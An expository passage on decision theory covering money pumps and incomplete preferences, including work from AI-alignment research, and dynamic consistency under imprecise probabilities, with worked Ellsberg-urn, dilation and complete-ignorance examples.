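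Wlodek Rabinowicz instead disputes the premise that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. He represents a person's incomplete preferences by the complete rankings she is undecided between. Suppose one ranks the orange first, then the apple, then the apple minus a payment, and another ranks the orange last. The first supports trading the apple for the orange, and the second supports trading the orange for the apple minus a payment. No ranking supports making both trades, so the sequence is irrational even though some ranking supports each trade. The same can also happen with E-admissibility. Gustafsson answers that the first trade looks acceptable only if the person ignores the second, or wrongly expects to decline it. He adds that a rule against sequences is of little use if it never changes what she should do at any given moment.

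Such a person's preferences may be indeterminate rather than incomplete. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) distinguishes the two and argues that the difference matters for money pumps. When preferences are indeterminate, it is unsettled which ranking the person has. This is close to the sensitivity-analysis reading of a set of utilities.

*There are no coherence theorems* addresses the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. Thornley points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions. He thinks one of these is probably false, namely that agents won't follow a policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. In the longer scheme, an agent with this policy who refuses the first offer must also refuse the second. If she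 then refuses the orange, she can't accept the orange minus a payment, so she keeps the apple. Refusing the first offer can therefore leave her only with the apple or the orange, without any payment, so she has no reason to pay as a precaution. The policy never requires her to choose against her preferences.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023), also from research on AI alignment, formalizes this reply. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the available plans that are acceptable at the time and picks one that it hasn't previously rejected. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Opportunism is the stricter standard because it also rules out the non-forcing scheme with the two trades. Petersen derives sufficient conditions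 for an agent with incomplete preferences to meet such standards.

The test of acceptability comes from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Bradley holds that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive. They need only satisfy a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. Bradley shows that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option to choose if and only if preferences meet this condition.

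These replies defend incomplete preferences by letting earlier choices restrict later ones. But as an agent turns down more options, it has fewer left to choose from, and it may come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Researchers call this trammelling. A commenter on Petersen's post objects that the rule doesn't prevent trammelling but moves all of it to the first step, when the agent settles on a plan. In the scheme with the fruit, an agent that has settled on the apple then behaves as if it prefers apples, although its preferences would also have allowed it to settle on the orange. Whether it may settle on the orange the next time it meets the same offers depends on whether the two occasions belong to one decision tree, a question that Machina's approach also leaves open.

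## Worked cases in which the two forms disagree

Under Gamma-maximin, a person may later prefer to abandon the plan she ranked first. This usually happens because backward induction combines a marginal with a conditional when no single distribution in her credal set has both.

### Ellsberg's urn with news before the bet

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other eighty are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, she receives a fixed payoff, 0 in one version and 1 in the other. If it isn't, she bets on black or red and receives 1 if she is right.

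The probability of red, r, can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Black has probability 1/3 and yellow has probability 2/3 − r. The table gives the values when yellow pays 1.

| Bet if the ball is not yellow | Expected value at the start | Lower prevision at the start | Chance of winning after "not yellow" | Lower prevision after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3r ÷ (1 + 3r) | 0 |
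| Black | 1 − r | 1/3 | 1 ÷ (1 + 3r) | 1/3 |

In the earlier example of an urn of ninety marbles, a Gamma-maximin agent plans to bet on red but bets on black when she hears that the marble is not yellow. If yellow pays nothing, her initial lower previsions are 0 for red and 1/3 for black, so she plans to bet on black and does so.

Her two plans match the choices people typically make in Ellsberg's problem. But the two versions offer the same options after "not yellow", so Hanany and Klibanoff conclude that no model that implies backward induction can produce both choices in this tree.

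The reversal arises because backward induction combines two incompatible worst cases when it values the plan to bet on red. After "not yellow", the worst case for red is r = 0, when all the remaining balls are black. At the chance node, where yellow pays 1, the worst case is r = 2/3, when yellow has probability zero. Together, these give the plan a value of 0, as if all 120 balls were black, although the agent knows that only forty are. For the plan to bet on black, r = 2/3 is the worst case at both stages, so the value remains 1/3.

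The reversal also occurs with a narrower range of probabilities. In Hanany and Klibanoff's numerical example, r lies between 1/4 and 5/12. At the start, the lower prevision is 2/3 for the plan to bet on red and 7/12 for the plan to bet on black. After the agent learns "not yellow", the lower previsions are 3/7 for red and 4/9 for black, so the agent still switches to black, though the margin is only 1/63.

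Instead of updating every distribution by Bayes' rule, the agent can use maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the news its highest probability. With r between 0 and 2/3, she keeps only r = 2/3 and then gives red a probability of 2/3. She carries out her plan to bet on red when yellow pays 1 but abandons the one to bet on black when yellow pays nothing. According to Hanany and Klibanoff, every rule for updating Gamma-maximin preferences in the earlier literature reverses at least one of the two plans.

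Maximality does not produce a reversal, because it compares the bets by their difference, in which the prize for yellow cancels out. At the start, red is better than black by r − 1/3, which ranges from −1/3 to 1/3. After "not yellow", the difference is

(r − 1/3) ÷ (r + 1/3),

which ranges from −1 to 1/3. Neither bet is better under every distribution at either time, so maximality accepts both bets throughout, in both versions. But this also means that it doesn't explain Ellsberg's pattern. It permits the typical choices and their opposites equally.

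The Gamma-maximin agent seems irrational because she changes her mind on hearing news that she had already planned for. When yellow pays 1 and she foresees that the news will lead her to bet on black, she would even pay any amount less than 1/3 to avoid hearing it. Hearing the news is worth only 1/3 to her, whereas without it she can bet on red or yellow together, which has a lower prevision of 2/3.

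In her defence, the news removes a hedge. At the start, red and yellow together account for eighty balls, however they are divided. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, a bet on red depends entirely on the unknown number of red balls. Like Machina, Hanany and Klibanoff think she may still take into account the branch that the news ruled out, and they let her later beliefs depend on her plan and on the options she had.

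Epstein and Schneider accept that a similar urn is a difficult case for their theory, because using the rectangular hull would reverse the agent's intuitive preference at the start. They think such conflicts arise only when people have intuitive preferences about bets that the next piece of news won't settle.

### Dilation

Some news makes a person less certain whatever it is. Suppose an agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin has landed heads. An envelope contains a card that is either red or black. She has no idea which, but she knows the coin and the card are independent. Someone who can see both will tell her whether they match, meaning heads with red or tails with black.

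Let q be the probability that the card is red, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of a match is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. The probability of heads and a match together is ½q, so the probability of heads given a match is q. By the same reasoning, the probability of heads given no match is 1 − q. The agent began with a probability of exactly 1/2 for heads, but after either answer its probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

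This effect is called dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler (2015), in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, trace it to correlations that differ across the credal set. A match is evidence against heads if q is below 1/2 and for heads if q is above 1/2. The opposite is true when there is no match. They prove that news dilates the probability of an event exactly when, for every possible answer, the event and the answer are negatively correlated under the distributions near the lower limit of the conditional probability and positively correlated under those near the upper limit. The agent still knows that the coin is fair, but she does not know in which direction her new evidence points.

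Now suppose that, after hearing the answer, she can exchange the ticket for a sure 0.4.

| Plan | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | Lower prevision at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket either way | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Keep it only after a match | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Keep it only after no match | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Take 0.4 either way | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

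At the start, Gamma-maximin selects the plan to keep the ticket. After either answer, the ticket has a lower prevision of 0, so she takes the 0.4. If she foresees this, she expects to have 0.4 after hearing the answer and a ticket worth 0.5 otherwise, so she would pay any amount below 0.1 not to be told.

The worst case for the ticket is q = 0 after a match and q = 1 after no match. Backward induction combines the two and values the plan to keep the ticket at 0. The combined distribution makes tails certain, although she knows the coin is fair. The rectangular hull contains this distribution and others that give heads any probability from 0 to 1. Using the hull would restore agreement between her plan and her later choice, but she would have to take the 0.4 from the start and give up her knowledge that the coin is fair.

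Maximality gives the same result as it did for one coin tossed twice. It permits either the ticket or the 0.4 after each answer, but at the start it rules out the plan to take 0.4 whatever the answer.

The range of probabilities can be narrower, and the news can be the result of a fair coin toss. In Pedersen and Wheeler's version, an uncertain event has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent can either bet $1 on whether the event matches the toss or pay 50 cents not to bet. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of zero, so she prefers it. After either result, its expected value could be as low as −$0.80, so she pays the 50 cents.

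One response is to change the updating rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares several rules and considers a problem like the one with the card. It finds that Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, leaves the original interval unchanged after either answer. The rule has this effect for the coin and the card because the belief-function model does not include their independence. Of all the joint distributions with a fair coin, the rule keeps those that make the news as likely as possible. After a match, this leaves only the distribution in which the card is red exactly when the coin lands heads, so heads keeps its probability of 1/2.

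Changing the updating rule can also produce the opposite effect, contraction, where the interval narrows whatever the person learns. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* treats this as no less unsettling than dilation. If every possible answer would rule out the same probabilities, it is hard to see why the person had to hear the answer first. In the urn example, Dempster's rule coincides with maximum likelihood updating, so it too would reverse one of the agent's two plans.

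### Good's theorem on free information

The agent's willingness to pay for ignorance conflicts with a well-known result by the statistician I. J. Good. He proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility with a single distribution never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes two forerunners of the argument, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

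The proof is short. Suppose the evidence will reveal which of the events S1, …, Sn has occurred, and the person must choose an act from a finite set. If she waits, she can choose the best act for each answer, so her expected utility is

p(S1) × max E(Z | S1) + … + p(Sn) × max E(Z | Sn),

where each maximum is over the available acts Z. If she chooses at once, she must use the same act after every answer, so she gets

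max [p(S1) E(Z | S1) + … + p(Sn) E(Z | Sn)] = max E(Z).

The first quantity is at least as large as the second, because choosing the best act for each answer cannot be worse than using one act for all of them. If every answer has positive probability, the two are equal only when a single act is best whatever she learns.

The last step uses the law of total expectation, which lower previsions need not satisfy. If the credal set is rectangular for the events she will learn about, then L(Z) = L(L(Z | S)) and the proof works for Gamma-maximin too. Otherwise L(Z) can be greater than L(L(Z | S)), as with the ticket, where L(Z) = 0.5 and L(L(Z | S)) = 0.

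Good's theorem still holds for each distribution in the agent's credal set. If q is 0.8, for instance, the best plan is to keep the ticket after a match and take the 0.4 otherwise. This plan is worth ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6, so the news is worth 0.1. Across all values of q, the news is worth between 0 and 0.2. An agent who held any single distribution in the set would therefore not pay to avoid the news, but the agent who holds the whole set would pay up to 0.1, because the best way to use the news differs between distributions.

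Some critics take this as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities altogether. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that free information isn't always worth having, even for people with a single distribution. They point out that Good's argument assumes the person is certain that her preferences won't change and that she will update by Bayes' rule and keep maximising expected utility. Even under those assumptions, the argument can fail if her probabilities are only finitely additive. In the earlier lottery over whole numbers, for example, hearing any number would lead her to accept a gamble with an expected value of −1/4, so she would pay up to 1/4 not to hear it.

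Dilation and finitely additive probabilities both lead people to refuse free information, yet theorists tend to blame the decision rule in cases of dilation and the probabilities in cases like the lottery. Pedersen and Wheeler question this difference. In their view, whether someone should follow Good's advice depends on her uncertainty model and her decision rule, which in turn depend on her beliefs, values and goals.

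In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016) take a position between Good and his critics. They start from a conflict between two appealing claims, that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence and that rational people may have imprecise beliefs. They prefer decision theories that only permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to. This preference counts against Gamma-maximin with backward induction, which requires the agent to pay to avoid the evidence, but not necessarily against E-admissibility.

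### Seidenfeld's sequential example

Refusing information is more clearly a mistake if, whatever happens, the person ends up with less than she could have had. Seidenfeld (2004), in *A Contrast Between two Decision Rules*, compares Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility and gives a sequential example in which backward induction under Gamma-maximin leads to a plan worse than another available plan. Adding an earlier decision to the coin and card problem produces the same kind of result.

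The agent can pay 0.05 to keep the ticket without learning whether they match. If she doesn't pay, she learns whether they match and then chooses between the ticket and the sure 0.4, as before.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Lower prevision at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to avoid the news, keep the ticket | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Hear the news, keep the ticket either way | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hear the news, take 0.4 either way | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
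| Hear the news, keep the ticket only after a match | 1 or 0.40 | 0 or 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Hear the news, keep the ticket only after no match | 1 or 0.40 | 0 or 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the last two rows, the payoff also depends on whether the coin and the card match. The normal form selects the second row. Backward induction eliminates that plan, because after either answer Gamma-maximin selects the 0.4. Hearing the news is therefore worth 0.40 to the agent and avoiding it is worth 0.45, so she pays to avoid it. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, she ends up with 0.05 less than if she had heard the news and kept the ticket.

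The missing combination is the same as before. Backward induction eliminates the second plan by treating the card as certainly black after a match and certainly red after no match. The agent's uncertainty about the card allows either one, but no single distribution contains both, because within a distribution q has the same value after both answers.

Under E-admissibility, the agent doesn't have to pay. She may keep the ticket after either answer, because keeping it maximises expected utility for some value of q. If she plans to keep it, she can hear the news and follow her plan without acting against her preferences. If she thinks she might take the 0.4 instead, E-admissibility may also allow her to pay. As Pedersen and Wheeler put it, the criterion permits people to reject free information but never requires them to.

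They also describe a way to avoid the refusal. The person first finds the E-admissible options, then chooses the one that maximises expected utility under a least informative distribution. In this example, that distribution would naturally give red and black equal probabilities. The ticket is then worth 0.5 after either answer, so she keeps it and has no reason to pay. The drawback is that her final choice relies on a single distribution, which she hoped to avoid by using a credal set.

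Seidenfeld responds by rejecting Gamma-maximin and keeping dilation. A defender of Gamma-maximin can reply that the agent ranks the best plan first at the start and loses only because she cannot count on herself to carry it out. *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities* (Jaffray 1999) makes this point about decision criteria for imprecise probabilities in general. In Jaffray's account, she avoids the loss if she can commit to her original plan, like McClennen's resolute agent.

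Keeping to a plan is harder to justify for a Gamma-maximin agent than for someone who uses E-admissibility. Here the plan requires the Gamma-maximin agent to keep a ticket that she now ranks strictly below the 0.4.

### Complete ignorance

The agent with the envelope knew that the coin was fair but knew nothing about the card. Suppose instead that she knows nothing about any of the possibilities, so her credal set contains every distribution. A gamble's lower and upper previsions are then its lowest and highest payoffs. In *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, Giang (2012) asks which ways of valuing gambles remain consistent over time in this situation.

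No single distribution can represent complete ignorance in Giang's sense, because he requires every event that is neither certain nor impossible to be equally plausible. If each of three possibilities has probability 1/3, the event that one of the first two occurs has probability 2/3. But under the set of all distributions, that event and each single possibility have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

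Giang also assumes that a person who starts in complete ignorance stays ignorant about whatever possibilities remain after she learns something. This follows naturally from treating all possibilities alike, but it prevents her from learning by experience. If she is completely ignorant about a sequence of coin tosses, she learns nothing about the next toss even after seeing a thousand heads in a row.

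Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed in the early 1950s that, under some plausible conditions, only the best and worst payoffs matter to a choice made in complete ignorance. Hurwicz's criterion, a common compromise, scores each option by a weighted average of the two. The next example shows that using it can lead a person to abandon her plan.

Suppose an agent faces three possible states and values each option at the average of its best and worst payoffs. In state 1 she receives nothing. If she learns that state 1 is not the true state, she can take 0.6 for certain or a bet that yields nothing in state 2 and 1 in state 3. At the start, the plan to bet has payoffs from 0 to 1 and is worth 0.5, while the plan to take 0.6 has payoffs from 0 to 0.6 and is worth 0.3, so she plans to bet. Once she has ruled out state 1, the bet is still worth 0.5, but the alternative is now worth 0.6, so she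 takes the 0.6 instead.

The disagreement in this case comes from how the criterion averages payoffs. In the other cases a combination of marginals and conditionals is missing, but the set of all distributions already contains every such combination. At the start, the bet's payoff of 1 has a weight of 1/2. In backward induction, she first averages it with the 0 in state 2, which gives 0.5, and then averages that with the 0 in state 1, which gives 0.25. The payoff's weight falls to 1/4 because she counts the risk of receiving nothing twice.

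Giang calls a criterion sequentially consistent if the value of a gamble is the same whether a person calculates it all at once or works backwards from what she might learn. He assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that her ranking of gambles is complete, and that a gamble's value depends only on its lowest and highest payoffs. He also requires that a sure payoff is worth its face value, that improving a payoff never lowers the gamble's value, and that the value changes continuously with the payoffs.

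Write g(x, y) for the value of a gamble whose lowest payoff is x and whose highest is y. Suppose the gamble pays x in several states, and she will learn whether one of these is the true state. If it is, she has x for certain, and if it isn't, the gamble still has payoffs x and y. Sequential consistency therefore requires

g(x, y) = g(x, g(x, y)).

The same argument with a state that pays y gives

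g(x, y) = g(g(x, y), y).

Hurwicz's criterion with equal weights violates the first equation, since g(0, 1) = 0.5 but g(0, 0.5) = 0.25.

Let a = g(0, 1), the sure payoff that she finds as good as a gamble with payoffs of 0 and 1. The two equations give g(0, a) = a and g(a, 1) = a. If x is at most a and y is at least a, then g(x, y) must lie between g(0, a) and g(a, 1), so it also equals a. Giang uses continuity to show that the value is the lower payoff when both are above a, and the higher payoff when both are below a. The value is therefore always the median of the gamble's lowest payoff, its highest payoff and a.

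When a is 0, the person maximises the lowest payoff, and when a is 1, she maximises the highest. These two rules and the rules for values of a between 0 and 1 are the only criteria that meet all of Giang's conditions. Hurwicz's criterion fails at least one of the conditions for every weight strictly between 0 and 1. The table applies the rules to the three-state example.

| Rule | Plan to bet, at the start | Plan to take 0.6, at the start | Bet, after ruling out state 1 | 0.6, after ruling out state 1 |
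|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest payoff (a = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Giang's rule with a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Highest payoff (a = 1) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hurwicz's criterion, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

None of Giang's rules reverses a strict preference here, but the first two rank the plans equally at the start and later rank the 0.6 strictly higher. So backward induction finds one of the best initial plans, but not all of them. This happens for the same reason as in the earlier examples of branches that may have probability zero.

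These rules are consistent partly because they ignore many differences between payoffs. With a = 0.5, a gamble that pays 0 or 0.5 has the same value as one that pays 0.5 or 1, although the second always pays at least as much as the first. Under the rule that maximises the lowest payoff, a gamble that pays 0 or 1 is no better than a certain 0. Giang notes that critics often find the rules based only on the lowest or the highest payoff too extreme, and that Hurwicz's criterion seems more reasonable apart from its inconsistency.

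He also proposes complete ignorance, where the credal set contains every distribution, as a test for more general decision rules. A rule that is sequentially consistent for every credal set must be consistent for this one. Gamma-maximin passes, since it then maximises the lowest payoff, but it is inconsistent for other sets, such as those for the urn and the coin. A rule that averages lower and upper previsions fails the test.

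Hurwicz's criterion can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose that, before learning anything, the person can pay 0.05 to commit to the bet. This option pays 0.95 in state 3 and −0.05 in the other two states, so with equal weights it is worth 0.45. If she waits, she expects to take the 0.6 when state 1 is ruled out, and she values that plan at only 0.3. She therefore pays, although waiting and then betting would leave her 0.05 better off in every state. Jaffray describes a tree with the same result for someone who ranks gambles by the sum of their highest and lowest payoffs, which gives the same ranking as equal weights.

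Jaffray replies that she can notice the problem in advance and resolve to carry out the plan she ranked first. He doubts that we should treat her present and future selves as opponents in a game, because they belong to one mind and can't hide their intentions from each other. But if she keeps to that plan, her choice after ruling out state 1 will depend on what state 1 would have paid. If it had paid 1 instead of nothing, the plan to take 0.6 would have been worth 0.8 at the start and the plan to bet would have been worth only 0.5, so she would have resolved to take the 0.6.

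## What to do when the two forms disagree

A Gamma-maximin agent who plans to bet on red in the three-colour urn, but switches to black when she hears that the ball isn't yellow, can avoid this reversal in several ways. Siniscalchi's 2009 comment, *Two out of three ain't bad*, explains why each requires giving something up. One might want a theory of ambiguity to allow any attitude to ambiguity, let people ignore branches that can no longer occur, and have them carry out the plans they ranked first. It can do any two of these in full, but not all three. Seidenfeld replaces Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility, which gives up the complete ranking instead of one of these three aims.

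In that urn, black has probability 1/3, red has a probability r between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the rest. A winning bet on black or red pays 1, and yellow pays 0 in one version and 1 in the other.

### Enlarging the credal set

The agent can replace her credal set with its rectangular hull, but this restricts her attitude to ambiguity. The hull widens the known chance of black from 1/3 to the interval [1/9, 1], as it did for red in the urn of ninety marbles, and this changes the lower previsions of the plans.

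| Yellow pays | Bet if the ball is not yellow | Lower prevision, original set | Lower prevision, hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 0 | Red | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Black | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Red | 2/3 | 0 |

With the hull, she plans to bet on black in both versions and does so. This removes the reversal, but it also removes Ellsberg's pattern, which requires her to choose red when yellow pays 1. Narrowing the range for r doesn't restore the pattern. If r lies between 1/4 and 5/12, black's probability in the hull lies between 7/27 and 3/7. When yellow pays 1, the plan to bet on red is then worth 4/7, slightly less than the 7/12 for black.

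The agent has also given up her knowledge that a third of the balls are black, and would now sell a bet on black for 0.12. She would accept that price only if someone were going to announce whether the ball is yellow before revealing its colour. If she learned the colour in one step, the original set would already be rectangular and the bet would be worth 1/3 to her. So the announcement lowers the bet's value to her even if she has no decision to make after hearing it.

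Riedel and colleagues defend beliefs of this kind by separating the information a person receives from the credal set she uses. In their model, which extends one by Gajdos, Hayashi, Tallon and Vergnaud, she receives a set of possible distributions and selects her own set in response. Dynamic consistency requires the selected set to be rectangular. If it also had to lie within the set she received, it would contain only one distribution in the urn example, and she would have no aversion to ambiguity. Riedel and colleagues consider this worse than letting her select distributions that her information excludes.

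Two axioms limit which set of distributions the decision maker can select. The first, reduction, says that if her information is a single distribution, she uses that distribution. The second, local dominance, applies to acts whose payoffs she will know at the next stage. If one such act is at least as good as another under every distribution in her information, she must rank it at least as high. Together with dynamic consistency, these axioms keep her selected set inside the rectangular hull of her information, though she need not use the whole hull.

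The limit means that if the information is already rectangular, she selects nothing outside it, and that whatever news arrives, her updated beliefs contain only updates of distributions she was originally given. For example, after "not yellow", the hull gives black a chance between 1/3 and 1, just as the original set does. The strange distributions affect only how she values plans before the news arrives.

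Local dominance does not cover acts that take longer to resolve, because ambiguity on one branch can offset ambiguity on another, as yellow offsets red in this urn. For a similar reason, Riedel and colleagues do not want her to always treat her information as if it were its hull. Two bodies of information can have the same hull even when one is more precise, and if she treated both as that hull, she would have no reason to prefer the more precise one.

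This is a good defence for someone who will not give up dynamic consistency or the irrelevance of closed branches. But it doesn't restore the known chance of black, and similar losses occur when people learn from repeated observations. Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, finds that if investors who learn from past returns have multiple priors and ignore closed branches, their distributions can't all be exchangeable. A distribution is exchangeable if the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability, which is a natural assumption for tosses of a single coin. Knox therefore prefers to let closed branches matter, which allows a wider class of credal sets that he calls prismatic.

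### Letting beliefs depend on the plan

McClennen's resolute agent bets on red because she planned to, although she would bet on black if she faced the choice as a new problem. Hanany and Klibanoff instead change how she updates her beliefs, so that she no longer prefers black when she chooses. She applies Bayes' rule to only some of her distributions, and which ones depends on her plan and the options she had.

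One approach requires that, after an event E, the plan an agent chose is at least as good as any available plan that pays the same outside E. To satisfy this, she first finds the distributions in her set under which her plan is the best of these plans. She picks one of those distributions and uses it to calculate her plan's expected value given E. She may then keep any distribution that gives the plan at least this value given E, and she discards the others.

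The method works because the floor is now the plan's lower prevision. No alternative does better than the plan under the distribution that sets the floor, so none can have a higher lower prevision.

Suppose yellow pays 1, so she plans to bet on red. Red is at least as good a bet as black when r is 1/3 or more, so she can keep the distributions with r from 1/3 to 2/3. After she learns "not yellow", red's chance of winning is between 1/2 and 2/3 and black's is between 1/3 and 1/2, so she bets on red as planned. If yellow pays nothing, she plans to bet on black and keeps the distributions with r from 0 to 1/3. Black's chance after "not yellow" is then between 1/2 and 1, so she carries out this plan too and makes both of Ellsberg's choices.

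The floor is 1/2 because Hanany and Klibanoff let her randomise. If she tosses a fair coin to decide between black and red, she wins with probability 1/2 however many red balls there are, so the planned bet must be worth at least that much. Without randomisation, she could keep the range 1/6 to 2/3 for r when yellow pays 1, since both bets would then have a lower prevision of 1/3.

She could also keep only r = 1/3 in both versions, so that her beliefs don't depend on what yellow pays. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this solution is not general by adding another option. With their narrower range for r, from 1/4 to 5/12, suppose she can also take a sure 19/36 if the ball is not yellow. Her best plan in each version stays the same. But to carry out both plans, she must give black a chance of at least 19/36 in one version and red a chance of at least 19/36 in the other, and no single distribution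 does both.

No updating rule for Gamma-maximin can keep people to their plans in general if it ignores which options were available. A rule that does keep people to their plans can still ignore options that some other available plan beats on E, and it doesn't have to depend on which of several equally good plans the person chose. Under expected utility, by contrast, Bayes' rule keeps people to their plans without using information about the options.

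Hanany and Klibanoff's version of dynamic consistency is fairly weak, because it allows a strict preference for the plan to become indifference. Suppose yellow pays 1, and the agent can choose payoffs of 1 on black and 2 on red, or 3 on black and 0 on red, or any mixture of these. With r between 1/4 and 5/12, the even mixture, which pays 2 on black and 1 on red, is strictly best at the start. It is worth 4/3, while each unmixed option is worth 5/4. After she learns "not yellow", any updated beliefs that keep the even mixture optimal make her indifferent between it and the mixtures that pay more on black. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no rule of this kind can always preserve a strict preference for the plan, or always preserve the ranking of all the available plans that agree outside E.

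If the credal set is rectangular for the news, the rule that keeps as many distributions as possible keeps all of them, so it is the same as updating every distribution by Bayes' rule.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, also lets closed branches matter, but it keeps every distribution and records the payoffs on those branches. Each member of the set has a constant and weights on the states, which need not sum to 1. When the agent learns E, she keeps the weights on E without rescaling them individually, and adds to the constant the payoff she would have expected outside E. If yellow pays 1, each member then has a weight of 1/3 on black, a weight of r on red and a constant of 2/3 − r. A bet on red is worth r + (2/3 − r) = 2/3 under every member. A bet on black is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − r) = 1 − r, which can be as low as 1/3. The two plans had these same values at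 the start, so she has no reason to change her mind.

### The objection from sunk costs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. The paper's 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after seeing the decision analysed. Someone who violates basic rules of probability usually feels embarrassed when she sees the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people who make Ellsberg's choices should feel the same way once they see what those choices imply in decision trees.

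One of their examples concerns an agent who keeps to her plans. The prize is 10. Before the draw, she can pay S to raise the payoff for yellow from 0 to 10. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 20/3 − S. If she doesn't, her best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 10/3. She therefore pays if S is below 10/3.

If S is 3, she pays, learns that the ball isn't yellow and bets on red. If S were 4, she would keep her money and bet on black. Once she knows the ball isn't yellow, she faces the same bets on the same balls in both cases, apart from a sunk cost. Economics teachers tell students to ignore sunk costs, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think she should ignore hers too.

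Her bet changes, however, because paying also changes what yellow would have paid. The cost itself has no effect, since under Gamma-maximin subtracting the same amount from every payoff never changes a comparison. The example therefore adds little for someone who already accepts that closed branches can matter, though it shows how odd their influence can look.

Siniscalchi makes much the same reply. A person who follows Hanany and Klibanoff's rules is supposed to let her later beliefs depend on the context, so she isn't being inconsistent when she does. But he shares some of the unease, and is more troubled that an agent can receive the same information in two trees and perceive a different amount of ambiguity in each. In the urn, after the same announcement, black's chance can be anything from 1/2 to 1 if yellow would have paid nothing, but only from 1/3 to 1/2 if yellow would have paid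 1. He notes that this cannot happen to people whose choices reflect a single probability distribution.

Hanany and Klibanoff can answer that an agent who ignores closed branches can't carry out both of Ellsberg's choices in this tree. The disagreement is about whether it matters more to explain the typical choices or to have beliefs that depend only on evidence.

### Foreseeing one's own choices

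An agent who wants to ignore closed branches and keep her original credal set can instead accept that her preferences will change, and plan around the change. Economists call this consistent planning. Robert Strotz introduced it in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time, and described it as choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". McClennen's sophisticated agent also plans this way.

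Strotz and many later economists described consistent planning as a game between the successive selves of one person. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, objects that this leaves unclear what a single person is doing when she plans this way, and that her beliefs about her own future choices are hard to observe. He replaces the selves with a single initial preference ranking over whole decision trees as well as fully specified plans.

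His main example adds a safe option to an urn like this one. At the start, the agent can take a gamble that pays the usual amount if the ball is yellow and 1/2 if it is not. Or she can wait for the news and then bet on black or red. The table gives her Gamma-maximin values at the start, including those for trees where she could commit to a colour.

| Tree | Value if yellow pays 0 | Value if yellow pays 1 |
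|---|---|---|
| Wait, with only black available | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wait, with only red available | 0 | 2/3 |
| Safe option | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Wait, with both colours available | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the last row, she knows she will bet on black after the news, whatever yellow pays. When yellow pays nothing, this suits her, so she waits. When yellow pays 1, she would most like to commit to red, but she can't, so she takes the safe option.

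If yellow pays 1, the table also shows how an observer could detect her foresight. She prefers a tree that offers only red to one that offers only black, yet adding red to the black-only tree does not make it more valuable to her, probably because she expects to choose black. Siniscalchi turns this pattern into an axiom of sophistication, under which removing an option the person would not choose later does not change the tree's value. He also shows that, under suitable assumptions, an observer can infer her preferences at later nodes from how she ranks trees at the start.

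A separate axiom covers ties. If several options will be equally good at a later node, a consistent planner expects to take the one she prefers now. Siniscalchi keeps this axiom separate from sophistication because a sophistication axiom that also settled ties would, for almost all the usual models, imply a version of the sure-thing principle and exclude Ellsberg's choices.

His results do not depend on a particular criterion or updating rule, or on the person's attitude to risk or ambiguity. They apply to Allais's problem as well as to credal sets.

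### Information and commitment

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that consistent planning leads people to avoid information. For instance, when yellow pays 1, the agent would rather bet on red at once than first hear whether the ball is yellow, because she expects the news to make her bet on black. They say that a statistician who chose not to look at some of the available data should be embarrassed.

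They accept that people sometimes have good reason to restrict their own future choices. A player in a game may do this to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because reasoning can't remove the craving. But they see the agent's model of the urn as something she built to help her think. If the model would lead her to a choice she wants to prevent, they think she should change the model.

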